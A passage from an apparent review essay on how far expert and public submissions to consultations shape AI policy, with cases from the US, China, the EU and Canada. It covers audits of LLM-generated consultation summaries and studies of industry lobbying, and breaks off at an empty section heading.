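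The same approach could be very informative about AI. Suppose a government's draft analysis of compulsory testing didn't mention the invented virus trial, in which novices with a chatbot planned better than novices with a search engine. The researcher then submitted her trial, and the final analysis cited it to explain why developers must now test with novices. That would be far better evidence of influence than a paragraph of thanks, though someone should still check whether officials had found her preprint on their own.

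### What citations in government documents add

Other researchers count the studies cited in official documents instead of examining the consultation. This lets them cover far more material, but they learn less about why a study was cited.

In the United States, party has a large effect on how often science is cited in policymaking. Ruiz-Branch, in *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science*, reports that the 2025 study by Furnas and colleagues found that Democrats cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in congressional committees, and that the ratio in think tanks was five to one.

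Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, followed this up by examining citations in congressional reports and hearings and in think tank publications. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science* reports about 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 papers, only 6.7% of which had been cited by both parties. That share is low partly because the papers averaged little more than two citations each, so many must have had only one, which can come from only one side. Still, the results suggest that an election can change how much politicians use a study without any change in its quality.

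Think tanks also carry research to officials. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) reports that American government bodies at every level relied on them most heavily for science-based policy knowledge. A laboratory's finding can therefore reach a department through a think tank's report, and anyone who counts only direct citations will miss it.

*Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) draws on more than 1.2 million documents. A government outside the Global North may consult its own researchers and still take most of its evidence from abroad.

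*The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) uses academic publications on AI policy to compare the United States, Europe and South Korea. It can help to show that scholars who write about policy accept preprints, but it does not show whether officials act on them. Tran and colleagues' count of preprints in comments does not show this either.

Citations are a poor measure of influence even when the count is accurate. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (2025) describes an earlier project that traced the research behind 86 policy documents on childhood obesity in New South Wales, Australia, and concluded that citations alone could not show an effect on policy. Officials cite studies that changed nothing, and if Weiss is right about slow influence, they also absorb ideas they never cite.

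### The American AI Action Plan

Karakanta and colleagues compared the topics in the Action Plan submissions with those in the finished plan. They concluded that the plan mainly reflected private-sector concerns about security, policies and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns. The comparison does not by itself show that companies' submissions changed the plan.

The timing makes that inference weak. On 23 January 2025, two weeks before the White House opened the consultation, President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order linked this aim to economic competitiveness and national security and required officials to write the Action Plan.

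So the plan would probably have emphasised security and development even if no company had replied. Companies were answering a request that repeated the order's aim, so the order can explain why their submissions resemble the plan, even if the submissions had no influence on it.

The weak match between the plan and individuals' letters is also easy to explain, because nearly all the letters were about copyright and the plan was about infrastructure and international competition. The mismatch is a fair criticism of the plan if it should have dealt with copyright, but it is poor evidence that officials weighed the letters against company submissions and preferred the companies.

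A shared topic is also weak evidence of a shared position. Topic modelling would match a company's submission asking for looser controls on chip exports with a plan that tightens them, because both are about export controls.

The companies may still have influenced the plan by helping to shape the executive order before the consultation started, in private meetings or during the election campaign. Comparing submissions with the plan could not detect this. Researchers could learn more by looking for specific recommendations that appear in the plan but in neither the order nor the request, then checking whether officials adopted company proposals more often than university proposals on the same subject. They could start with IFP's list of organisations' recommendations.

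### Feedback in three countries

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that the United States, Australia and Colombia acknowledged comments but were not responsive to them, partly based on whether each government provided evidence that it had used the feedback. It is reasonable to expect this evidence from a democracy, but the test measures what a government discloses. A government that rewrote a policy because of one good submission would fail if it didn't say so, and a polished account of trivial edits might be enough to pass.

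The choice of countries also limits the comparison. Aaronson and Moreno picked these three partly because their governments published the comments, which leaves out governments that keep them private, such as Canada's. Even in Australia, much of the consultation was spoken. Besides the round tables with ministers, 345 people attended an online town hall and 140 more joined eight other round tables, and the government did not name them either. If a safety researcher changed an official's mind at one of these events, the published submissions would not show it.

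Their result therefore supports a criticism of how governments report back to the public. It doesn't show that the submissions had no effect.

### China's rules on generative AI

The largest documented change to an AI rule after a public consultation took place in China, where the government doesn't publish the comments. Brussee studied the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (2026). The CAC released draft rules on generative AI 132 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Observers called the draft unworkable but expected the CAC to keep it. Ten experts discussed it in an online forum, and none explicitly raised the possibility of a major rewrite.

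The CAC issued a very different text 64 days after comments closed. It dropped many of the security requirements, and it exempted research and development as well as systems that companies don't offer to the public.

To see whether this was unusual, Brussee compared drafts and final versions of 25 CAC documents. One of his measures was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Two identical texts score 1. Drafts changed less on topics where he judged the CAC's own preferences to be strong, such as censorship (median 0.78), than on topics where he judged them to be weak, such as the protection of personal information (median 0.53).

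Documents changed more when they involved more government bodies, but not, overall, when Brussee expected their topics to be controversial among the public. He concludes that consultation mainly brings out disagreements inside the state and helps to settle them without altering the state's basic priorities. In this case, the disagreements were between officials who put security first and officials who wanted the industry to grow.

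This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Twenty-five documents is a small sample, and Brussee had to assign the levels of preference and controversy himself. Word counts also don't measure how important a change is, since a single clause that exempts all research can matter more than several rewritten pages.

The missing comments make it even harder to tell why the draft changed. Companies may have persuaded the CAC that the draft would cripple them, or researchers may have explained that some of its demands were technically impossible. Another ministry may have objected in private, or the CAC may have received new instructions from above. Any of these could explain the same changes to the text. The case shows that an AI rule can change drastically after a draft comes out, even at an agency with a reputation for ignoring outsiders, but we can't tell from it what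 expert submissions contributed.

### From the EU's 2020 consultation to the AI Act

The European Commission consulted on AI in 2020 and proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act became law in 2024. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares the submissions with the final law. Lake used Sabatier's framework of rival coalitions to classify the beliefs in each submission, then looked for groups of submissions with similar beliefs.

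Companies, campaigners and public authorities, which are usually categorised separately, appeared in the same groups. The Act reflected beliefs about oversight, rule design and administrative responsibility more clearly than broad ethical claims or visions of Europe's technological future. Lake suggests that the legislative process filters out ideas that lawyers can't turn into an enforceable duty.

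Technical safety research might have an advantage if governments favor submissions they can turn into law. A method for testing whether safeguards fail can become a legal requirement fairly directly, while a general warning that AI could escape human control gives lawyers little to use in drafting one. Governments could more easily disregard a research group that submitted only the warning.

Laws mostly set duties and procedures and assign supervisors, whatever people say in consultations. Even if the Commission had received no submissions, the AI Act would have covered oversight much more than the meaning of a good society. To show that the submissions were filtered, one would have to find two similarly workable proposals and explain why only one was included in the law.

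Lake's comparison covers only the start and end of a four-year process, during which the European Parliament and the member states amended the Commission's text, and Lake doesn't present it as a causal account. A proposal from a 2020 submission might have been left out of the Commission's draft and added later by amendment, perhaps because someone else proposed it again. Following individual proposals through each version would show at which stage they entered the text, though not always who put them there.

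### Stronger tests of influence

Carpenter's warning against crediting a group with every policy change that matches its requests applies to most of these studies. A group may ask for something it already expects to get. For example, a trade association that hears informally that a ministry will delay a rule by six months can request that delay and then claim credit for it. According to Tran and colleagues, large computational studies have found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

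Researchers can do better by comparing requests within one rule, as Fan and Yao did, because every provision in it has the same minister, court and deadline. This requires a large sample and works best if people judge whether each change was substantive, since similarity scores were a poor measure of that.

Dated drafts help to narrow down why a policy changed. In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires agencies to disclose what changed in a significant rule during White House review. If an agency's draft required outside testing when it went to the White House but not when it came back, public comments probably weren't the reason for the change. Emails and minutes released under freedom of information laws can show when officials first discussed a study and whether they had already made up their minds.

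Researchers could also catch some false matches by running their matching software on comments that arrived too late to affect a rule. If the late comments resemble the final text as closely as those submitted on time, the resemblance must come from something other than influence.

In the most convincing design, a safety group with enough staff to answer only half of the coming consultations would write specific recommendations for all of them, then draw lots to decide which to submit. Governments would adopt some of the unsent recommendations anyway, and that adoption rate would provide the missing comparison. If they adopted 25% of the unsent recommendations and 35% of the submitted ones, the 10-percentage-point difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of submitting.

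The main obstacle is the number of recommendations needed. To reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, the group would need about 330 sent and 330 unsent recommendations, and more if recommendations to the same consultation tended to succeed or fail together. It would also have to keep the unsent ones out of meetings, articles and other groups' submissions. Few organisations that believed in their recommendations would agree to that.

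## How official summaries treat submissions

Ministers can read a few good studies but not tens of thousands of answers, so most submissions reach them only through an official summary. Summaries tend to keep a submission's theme and drop its evidence. Suppose the researcher from the hypothetical virus trial had submitted it to Canada's 2025 consultation on AI. The closest match in the official summary lists "the misuse of AI in sensitive sectors" among people's concerns. That line describes her theme fairly, but it omits both her finding that a chatbot doubled novices' scores and her comparison with a search engine.

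The Canadian consultation is unusually good evidence of what summaries leave out, because the government published the summary, the experts' reports and the public's raw answers, which let outsiders compare them.

### Canada's 30-day consultation

In September 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced a task force and a public consultation to prepare a new national AI strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) ran the consultation online from 1 to 31 October, asking 26 questions on eight subjects. Only three were about safety and public trust, according to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026), and most of the others were about research, business and adoption.

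The consultation drew 11,383 respondents, who wrote about 64,600 answers. ISED's summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), reports that 83% of respondents wrote as individuals and 13% described themselves as academics or researchers.

The AI minister, Evan Solomon, appointed the task force. Its 28 members delivered 32 reports. Four members covered safety and trust: Mary Wells, an engineering dean; Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the AI company Cohere; Taylor Owen, who runs a research centre on technology and democracy; and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student. The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government hurriedly added a law student after Black academics complained that the task force had no Black members.

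More than 160 organisations and individuals signed an open letter rejecting the process as rushed and dominated by industry. The organisers boycotted the official consultation and set up a "people's consultation", open until March 2026. An audit of the official responses therefore leaves out the views of people who refused to respond.

ISED sorted the answers with a survey program and a system built on language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models assigned the answers to themes and subthemes, and staff checked the results at several stages. ISED processed the task force's reports the same way. Some of the models' text went directly into the summary, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) dates to 2 February 2026.

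ISED reports that the system put at least 90% of answers in the right category. At 90%, about 6,500 answers would be in the wrong category. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that ISED did not publish its prompts or explain how it judged success. The figure covers only the sorting, and the summary can still leave out a correctly sorted answer when it reduces a whole category to one sentence. BetaKit also complains that the summary gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many people "strongly emphasized" a point.

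ISED also received nearly 300 policy papers and letters that did not follow its questions. They came from individuals, academics, businesses, government bodies and nongovernmental organisations, but ISED summarised only those from the last three groups and gave no reason. If a university team sent a paper instead of completing the form, someone in the ministry may have read it carefully, but the summary did not cover it.

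### Mahajan's audit

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (2026), Sachit Mahajan, a researcher at ETH Zurich, tested how well the summary matched the public's answers on two of the eight subjects: education, and safety and trust. He joined each person's answers on a subject into one text and removed texts in French, texts under five words, near-duplicates and off-topic material. This left 2,757 texts on safety and trust and 2,496 on education. ISED's summary of the online answers had six sentences on each subject.

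Mahajan then used a language model to turn each text and each summary sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and a standard measure called cosine similarity compares them. A person's coverage score is the similarity between their text and the closest summary sentence:

coverage = the highest of the six similarities.

A text's coverage is its highest score against any of the six sentences, so a text that scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 has a coverage of 0.6. A text therefore needs to resemble only one of the sentences to have high coverage.

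The official summary's mean coverage on safety and trust was 0.533. For comparison, Mahajan treated six randomly drawn people's texts as the summary and recalculated everyone's coverage. The mean over 2,000 such draws was 0.579, so the official summary scored 8% lower than random answers did. On education it scored 9% lower.

The comparison favours the random answers, because each is a whole text that may cover several points, whereas a summary sentence usually covers one or two. The random answers are also closer in style to the other answers than the summary is, since it is written like a ministry document. Mahajan's methods include a version of the summary rewritten to remove differences of style, but he does not report its score in his main results. He puts the probability of so low a score by chance at under 0.1%, but the official summary's score is only about two standard deviations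 below the random mean, which would normally correspond to about 2%.

Mahajan counts a person as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the mean. On safety and trust, the cut-off was 0.42, and 422 people (15.3%) fell below it. On education, 16.9% were excluded. These rates are very weak evidence of how well a summary covers people's submissions, because about 16% of cases in any bell-shaped distribution lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. A much better summary would raise both the mean and the cut-off, so it could still leave about the same share of people counted as excluded.

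The uneven spread of the low scores is more informative. Mahajan's software grouped the texts on safety and trust by content into seven groups, and a language model named each group based on ten typical texts. His main results give exclusion rates for five of the groups.

| Group, as the model named it | People | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
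| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summary left out dissent in particular. The first row supports him, since people in that group doubted that anyone could hold technology companies to account, and none of ISED's six sentences reports this doubt. ISED wrote that respondents saw oversight bodies as essential. If Wynne is right that officials define the problem before they consult, this omission is to be expected, because ISED had asked how to build trust and these people doubted that the institutions deserved it.

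The other groups fit his conclusion less well. The five groups in the table account for about 412 of the 422 excluded people, which leaves about ten among the 905 people in the remaining two groups. One of those two has the model-generated name "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness", and at most about 2% of its members can have been excluded. The summary did report "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demands for strict regulation. On education, too, only 0.7% of the sceptics were excluded, compared with 78.6% of those who criticised how schools were introducing the technology.

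The second row is harder to explain. Half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded, although ISED's first sentence on the subject says that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance. Perhaps these people wrote about particular rules that the summary left out, or perhaps their wording lowered the score. Mahajan accepts that low coverage is a reason to investigate, not proof of exclusion. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and officials report "concerns about job displacement", the score may be low even though the official version is a fair but bland generalisation.

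High coverage can also be misleading. Similarity scores of this kind mainly reflect what a text is about, so a person who opposes regulation may be counted as well covered by a sentence that supports it.

In a separate test, Mahajan extracted key phrases from the public's texts and from the summary. On safety and trust, 83% of the summary's phrases could be traced to the public, but only 18% of the public's phrases appeared in the summary. Six sentences could not hold most of the 2,265 phrases he extracted, so he goes too far in calling this pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression.

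The audit's most concerning finding for researchers is that unusual texts had lower coverage. A text's distance from the centre of its own group was the strongest predictor of its coverage. In the regression for safety and trust, an increase of one standard deviation in this distance went with a drop of 0.070 in coverage, well over half the standard deviation of the scores. Short texts also had lower coverage, and assertive ones had slightly higher coverage. A new safety result is unusual almost by definition, because few other people can report it. Few of the texts in the audit were probably research, so applying the finding to research is an extrapolation, but any method that looks for common themes will have trouble with a result that only one person submits.

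Mahajan repeated the scoring with two other models, and the same groups did badly each time. He attributes this to the way language models summarise, but his data can't establish that. ISED's staff had reviewed the models' work, and he had no human summary of the same answers to compare, so officials working without AI might have left out the same groups.

### The experts' disagreements

The task force's reports are a better test of how ISED treated expert advice, because anyone can read them. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, uploaded all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with ISED's summary. His *An Illusion of Consensus* finds that ISED consistently softened the experts' advice. Several experts had argued that Canada was too slow and had to choose between priorities, but ISED presented every subject as a priority and acknowledged few trade-offs.

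He found the largest gap on trust and safety. Nearly all the experts thought people had to trust AI before they would adopt it. Some wanted quick regulation, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies. But ISED reported "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation.

Geist also relied on AI summaries, but he asked the chatbots for areas of disagreement as well as major themes, while ISED designed its system to identify common themes. Two honest summaries of the same reports could differ for that reason alone.

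People who read the reports reached much the same conclusion, though. Murad Hemmadi, a reporter at The Logic, describes the split in *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026). Daniel Debow, who chairs the lobby group Build Canada, wanted no new regulation. Benjamin Bergen, then head of a technology industry group, thought it was too late to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate their future uses. Pineau preferred to apply existing laws and focus on observable, measurable risks. Adeyemi wanted to ban some uses outright, and Owen wanted a new regulator. A BetaKit reporter read all 348 pages for *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* and also found agreement on what was wrong with Canadian AI but wide variation in the remedies.

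So Geist's criticism holds even if we set aside the chatbots. ISED warned that its summary was not "a granular view", but a minister deciding whether to regulate needs to know that her advisers disagree on that question.

ISED's summary also left out the experts' evidence. *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (Owen, 2026) cites studies of chatbots that respond badly to users in a mental health crisis, amplify false information or reinforce distorted thinking. The summary mentions trust labels, independent audits and tiered risk assessments but cites no studies, so a reader can't tell which of these ideas had research behind them. Its passages on the experts' and the public's views of safety don't refer to catastrophic harm or to people losing control of AI systems.

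Experts still had several advantages over the public. ISED wrote about 165 words on the experts' comments on safety and trust and about 90 on the public's answers, although 28 people had written the reports and thousands had answered the questions. Each report also appeared under its author's name. An official who doubted the summary could read all the reports in a few days, but could not read all 64,600 answers in that time.

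ISED's summary treated the public better in one respect, acknowledging that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism. But Scassa found that the public's calls for regulation were less prominent by the end of the summary. The body reported demands for "meaningful regulation" and penalties, while the conclusion described a general consensus on certification, audits and AI literacy, which companies can largely manage themselves. Her reading is accurate, except that it overlooks a reference to strict liability laws in the conclusion's passage on security. She suspects that the consensus suited a government already heading in that direction.

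### What reached the national strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* acknowledges the 11,000 public submissions and the task force, and the minister's introduction says it "reflects their voices". But the strategy doesn't attribute any measure to a particular submission or report, so the table only shows where proposals and measures match.

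| Proposal | Public, in ISED's summary | Task force members | Strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark for trustworthy AI | Risk-based certification | Trust label (Olivier Blais) | Canada Trusted AI Certification |
| Disclosure of AI content | Clear disclosures about AI use | Labels and watermarks (Owen) | Work on watermarking and transparency |
| Regulation of chatbots | Strict regulation and penalties for generative AI | Digital Safety Commission covering AI (Owen); chatbot safety law (Adeyemi) | New online safety laws, including safe chatbot interactions |
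| National AI Safety Institute | Absent | Add security to its remit (Shelly Bruce) | C$50 million to expand it |
| Reporting of AI accidents | Absent | Incident reporting (Bruce, Cari Covent) | Named as a need, with no specific action |
| Bans on some uses | Absent | Prohibitions or "red lines" (Adeyemi, Wells) | Absent |

The certification scheme could have come from either side or from neither. It also suits a government that wants more people to use AI, since it reassures customers without requiring anyone to change a product.

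The Digital Safety Commission is the clearest match with an expert's proposal. Six days after the strategy came out, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced a bill to impose safety requirements on social media and AI chatbots and create the commission to enforce them. Owen had recommended a commission with that name and asked for its powers to cover AI. But the name came from an earlier online harms bill, C-63, as Owen's report makes clear. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that C-63 died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, nine months before the consultation. Hemmadi reports that Owen had also advised the government on the policy behind that bill. Any influence he had on the commission may therefore have come mostly from that earlier work.

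The task force is more likely to have influenced the addition of chatbots to the bill. Owen and Adeyemi both asked for rules on chatbots, and Owen cited research on the harm chatbots do. But the minister kept consulting after the summary came out, so the addition may have had other sources. *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs* (Karadeglija, 2026), a Canadian Press article from May, reported that he had recently met labour leaders, environmentalists and young people. Dated drafts of the bill, or emails between officials, could show when chatbots were added and whose work the drafters had read.

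The funding for the Canadian AI Safety Institute matters most to safety researchers. The institute is to track new risks, carry out technical research and evaluate AI models. ISED's summary didn't mention the institute in either passage on safety, so officials who wanted to expand it must have drawn on something else, perhaps Bruce's report or the institute's own plans. Officials can therefore still adopt a proposal that a summary omits. Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency, was also well placed to make her case in person.

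The strategy also promises support for AI models "built with safety at their core" and praises LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, was on the task force, but the recommendations BetaKit highlighted from his report were about an international AI coalition and investment in security technology. Bengio was already one of the best-known scientists in Canada, so LawZero may have gained this support through its reputation, with little help from the report.

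The strategy makes no specific commitment to accident reporting, but in July 2026 ISED opened a second consultation, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), with the tracking of serious incidents as one of its five subjects. Bruce and Covent had asked for such reporting a few months earlier. Weiss would expect this kind of change, in which an expert's idea first alters the questions officials ask. Many people outside Canada had also been proposing incident reporting, so the timing is only weak evidence that these two reports led to its inclusion.

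Overall, the strategy took up expert and public proposals that fitted its aim of increasing trust and adoption. It left out bans and a general AI law, which some experts wanted and others opposed. This would be expected if ministers had chosen their direction early. Solomon had said soon after taking office that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", and BetaKit noted that much of the summary echoed what he and Carney had been saying before the consultation.

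### When machines sort the answers and write them

Other governments are also automating this work. The British government built a tool called Consult, which uses a language model to find themes in consultation responses and sort the responses by theme. Its first live trial, in 2025, covered more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials compared the tool's sorting with their own, and the government reported that the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. A later evaluation used more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The tool sorted them in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

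These evaluations are more direct than Mahajan's because they compare a machine with people doing the same task. They show that a model can do much of the sorting. But the ranking of themes depends mostly on the common responses, so a tool could misfile every unusual technical submission and still get the ranking right. Officials could test whether summaries keep such research by planting a few submissions with important and unusual findings among thousands of ordinary ones and checking how many of those findings appear in the finished summary. ISED consulted outside experts on how to find "meaningful minority opinions", but it hasn't reported how many its system found.

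Language models are also changing what officials receive. Arsenault and Kreps found that people can draft comments much more easily with a model's help. Mahajan's results suggest that summaries could also cover these comments better, since a model can easily turn a short, hesitant answer into a long, assertive one. Companies and campaign groups would benefit as much as individuals, and researchers would lose some of the advantage they now get from writing well.

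Alex Kohut, a Canadian pollster, told the Canadian Press that some people may have used AI to complete ISED's long questionnaire. He warned that, because AI also sorted the answers, the result could be "a robot telling a robot what to do for the policy".

AI also makes mass comment campaigns harder to detect. Mahajan's filter looked for nearly identical wording and removed only two texts from each subject. A campaigner could ask a model for a thousand differently worded versions of one letter, and such a filter would probably miss nearly all of them. Officials would then treat one campaigner's view as a thousand independent ones, and a summary based on common themes would give it more space. ISED's 2026 survey on transparency was anonymous, so officials would struggle to trace such letters to one source.

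## Interviews, surveys and experiments with officials

Some researchers have asked officials what they value, and others have sent officials evidence and recorded what they did with it. Both methods are meant to show what officials think when they read a study, which can't be learned by comparing a draft rule with the final version. Officials generally speak well of research, and in experiments they often change their minds when they receive it. But the officials in these experiments mostly heard from one side, whereas a researcher who answers a consultation competes with other submissions and with companies that talk to officials in private.

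### What former regulators say they want

Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024) surveyed 115 former EPA regulators for *Understanding the Factors That Impact Federal Rulemaking*. According to Tran and colleagues, the respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This should encourage safety researchers, since few other commenters can offer new measurements.

Officials may be swayed by things other than those they say they value, though. Regulators are legally expected to decide on the evidence, so saying they gave way to a senator would mean admitting to bad practice. Former officials have less to lose by being candid, but they have to remember what persuaded them, perhaps years later.

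Officials can be grateful for a comment that changes nothing, for instance because it will help defend the draft in court. The people who read comments closely often don't make the final decision, so a specialist may find a study convincing and then be overruled by a political appointee who has not read it. A survey would reveal more about influence if it asked regulators to name the last rule that a comment had changed and describe the comment.

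Officials who want data also want it in a particular form. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health* (Meyer, Boxer and colleagues, 2026) draws partly on a 2023 symposium at Duke University whose speakers included staff from the EPA and the White House budget office. Meyer and colleagues explain that each agency has its own requirements for the studies it will use, and that academics often don't know them. Policymakers rely on systematic reviews, which use fixed rules to gather all the research on a question and often keep only about 5% of the papers first found. Some of the rejected papers were presumably off the subject, because such reviews start with a broad search. But Meyer and colleagues think academics could make more of their work usable with fairly minor changes to how they usually work.

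The main advice to researchers is to find out what an agency needs before designing a study. Legal deadlines often force agencies to decide with incomplete data, and their final decisions commonly state what remained uncertain. Researchers can use those statements as a list of useful experiments. In one case, a published description of how a chemical causes harm noted a lack of evidence from living organisms, and a team then ran an experiment to provide it.

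Meyer and colleagues credit academic research with laying the foundation for the 2024 US drinking water limits on PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals. Toxicologists had studied PFAS both singly and in mixtures, and the EPA used a method that counts their combined effect. The research may well have influenced the limits, but Meyer and colleagues work in the field and do not trace how the agency reached its decision. In another of their examples, the EPA lacked data on mixtures of certain insecticides, so it set up its own research programme to get the data.

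This advice could have helped the researcher with the virus trial. If she had asked officials whether they would accept a written plan as evidence, they might have told her that they needed to see novices attempt the laboratory work. She would have had to ask well before the consultation opened, since there would be no time to run a new trial during it.

### Meetings that leave little record

Companies have conversations of this kind far more often than researchers or campaign groups do, at least in the one field with a detailed count. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied how outsiders took part in the EPA's rules on toxic air pollution. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the period before the agency published a draft averaged a little less than four years, during which the EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outsiders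 per rule. That was more than twice the number of comments it later received. The EPA had 170 times as many contacts with industry as with public interest groups, and ten times as many as with state regulators.

On those figures, the EPA had about one contact with a public interest group per rule before the draft appeared. Contact doesn't necessarily lead to influence, and some of the industry contacts were probably requests for emissions data that only the factories had. But the figures help explain why comments seldom change a rule's basic approach. By the time comments arrived, the agency had been discussing the rule for years, mainly with the companies it was about to regulate.

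The evidence on AI is thinner and points the same way. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023. Industry had hired 85% of those in Washington, but it sent only 48% of the comments from organisations in NTIA's accountability consultation that year. Lobbyists and comments aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that universities and nonprofit groups have a much larger share of the written comments than of the meetings. Industry also accounted for 77% of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023.

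To learn what happens in such meetings, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer which risks, measures and policies officials discuss | 15 |
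| Advocacy | Meet officials and invite them to dinners, panels and briefings | 13 |
| Academia | Fund research and supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their systems or release favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Trade on technical reputation or social prestige | 7 |
| Media | Influence what the press reports | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to candidates, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
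| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt official work | 1 |

Only one expert raised information overload, which is surprising because overload is how information capture works in Wagner's theory. That expert thought industry's many comments on NIST's risk framework might be a limited example. Nine interviewees described nearly the opposite problem, that companies withhold information that officials need. They mentioned how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with earlier models, and how little companies say about their training data.

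If these experts are right, independent tests of AI systems should be especially valuable to officials, who can't get the facts elsewhere. But only two of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews were with people from government, one current and one former congressional staffer. The others were with people at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the interviewees had the job of reading a docket at a federal agency, so the people most likely to notice a flood of submissions were missing. The numbers therefore show how common an impression was among AI policy experts, and the list that Wei and colleagues showed them may have prompted some of the answers.

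The interviewees' explanations are more informative than the counts. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they have more figures than the officials and can produce more on demand. A safety researcher's submission full of measurements may therefore shift the debate to technical details, where the developer has the advantage, unless someone independent can check the developer's reply. The same interviewee thought that giving congressional offices more technical staff sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Whether that is a benefit depends on how good the extreme proposals are.

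Several interviewees described how companies influence research itself. A company can find scholars who already agree with it and put them on advisory boards or endow their posts, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to change their views. Each of their papers may be honest, but officials will see more papers on the company's side than they otherwise would. Academics also often depend on companies for the computing power to study large models, which gives them a reason to choose questions that suit those companies.

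Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private. Counts of public submissions may therefore overstate how many companies want binding rules.

Private meetings also stop researchers from answering their critics. The developer's lobbyist might tell an official that the company has fixed the chatbot since the virus trial. If the company made this claim in the docket, the researcher could test the new version and report whether the claim was true, but she can't do that if she never hears it. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite few sources in comments, but they note that industry has a much greater advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, so a company that cites little in its comment may be making its case elsewhere.

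None of this proves regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues use that term only when industry influence produces a policy against the public interest, and most of their interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had reached that point in early 2024. More of them worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none than worried that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Companies also give officials information they can't get from anyone else. The former staffer recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that served the company.

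### A map drawn from the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for the same kinds of influence in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing law. The team then labelled the mechanisms in 100 articles, 25 of which researchers had collected in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

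The team found 249 instances. It also recorded the arguments against regulation that the articles reported. The most common were that rules stifle innovation (16 articles) and that they are red tape (15). The red tape argument often appeared in articles that also described lobbying or private meetings with regulators.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Neither figure reliably shows how common private lobbying is. The forum figure is high partly because the forum's members had been collecting articles about capture, and the Reuters figure leaves out any private meeting that journalists didn't hear about.

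The labels also depended a good deal on who applied them. Two team members read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They then discussed the disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Discussion can correct oversights, but a different team might have reached quite different totals.

Birhane and colleagues define capture more broadly than Wei and colleagues. Their list of mechanisms includes exaggerating what a product can do and sponsoring events, whether or not any policy changed as a result. They state that their analysis can't measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms affect regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which the count alone doesn't justify. They also rely on earlier investigations, including reports that the EU's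 code of practice for general-purpose AI grew weaker with each draft. Their list is most useful as a set of other explanations to rule out before crediting a company's or researcher's submission with changing a policy.

### Sending officials evidence

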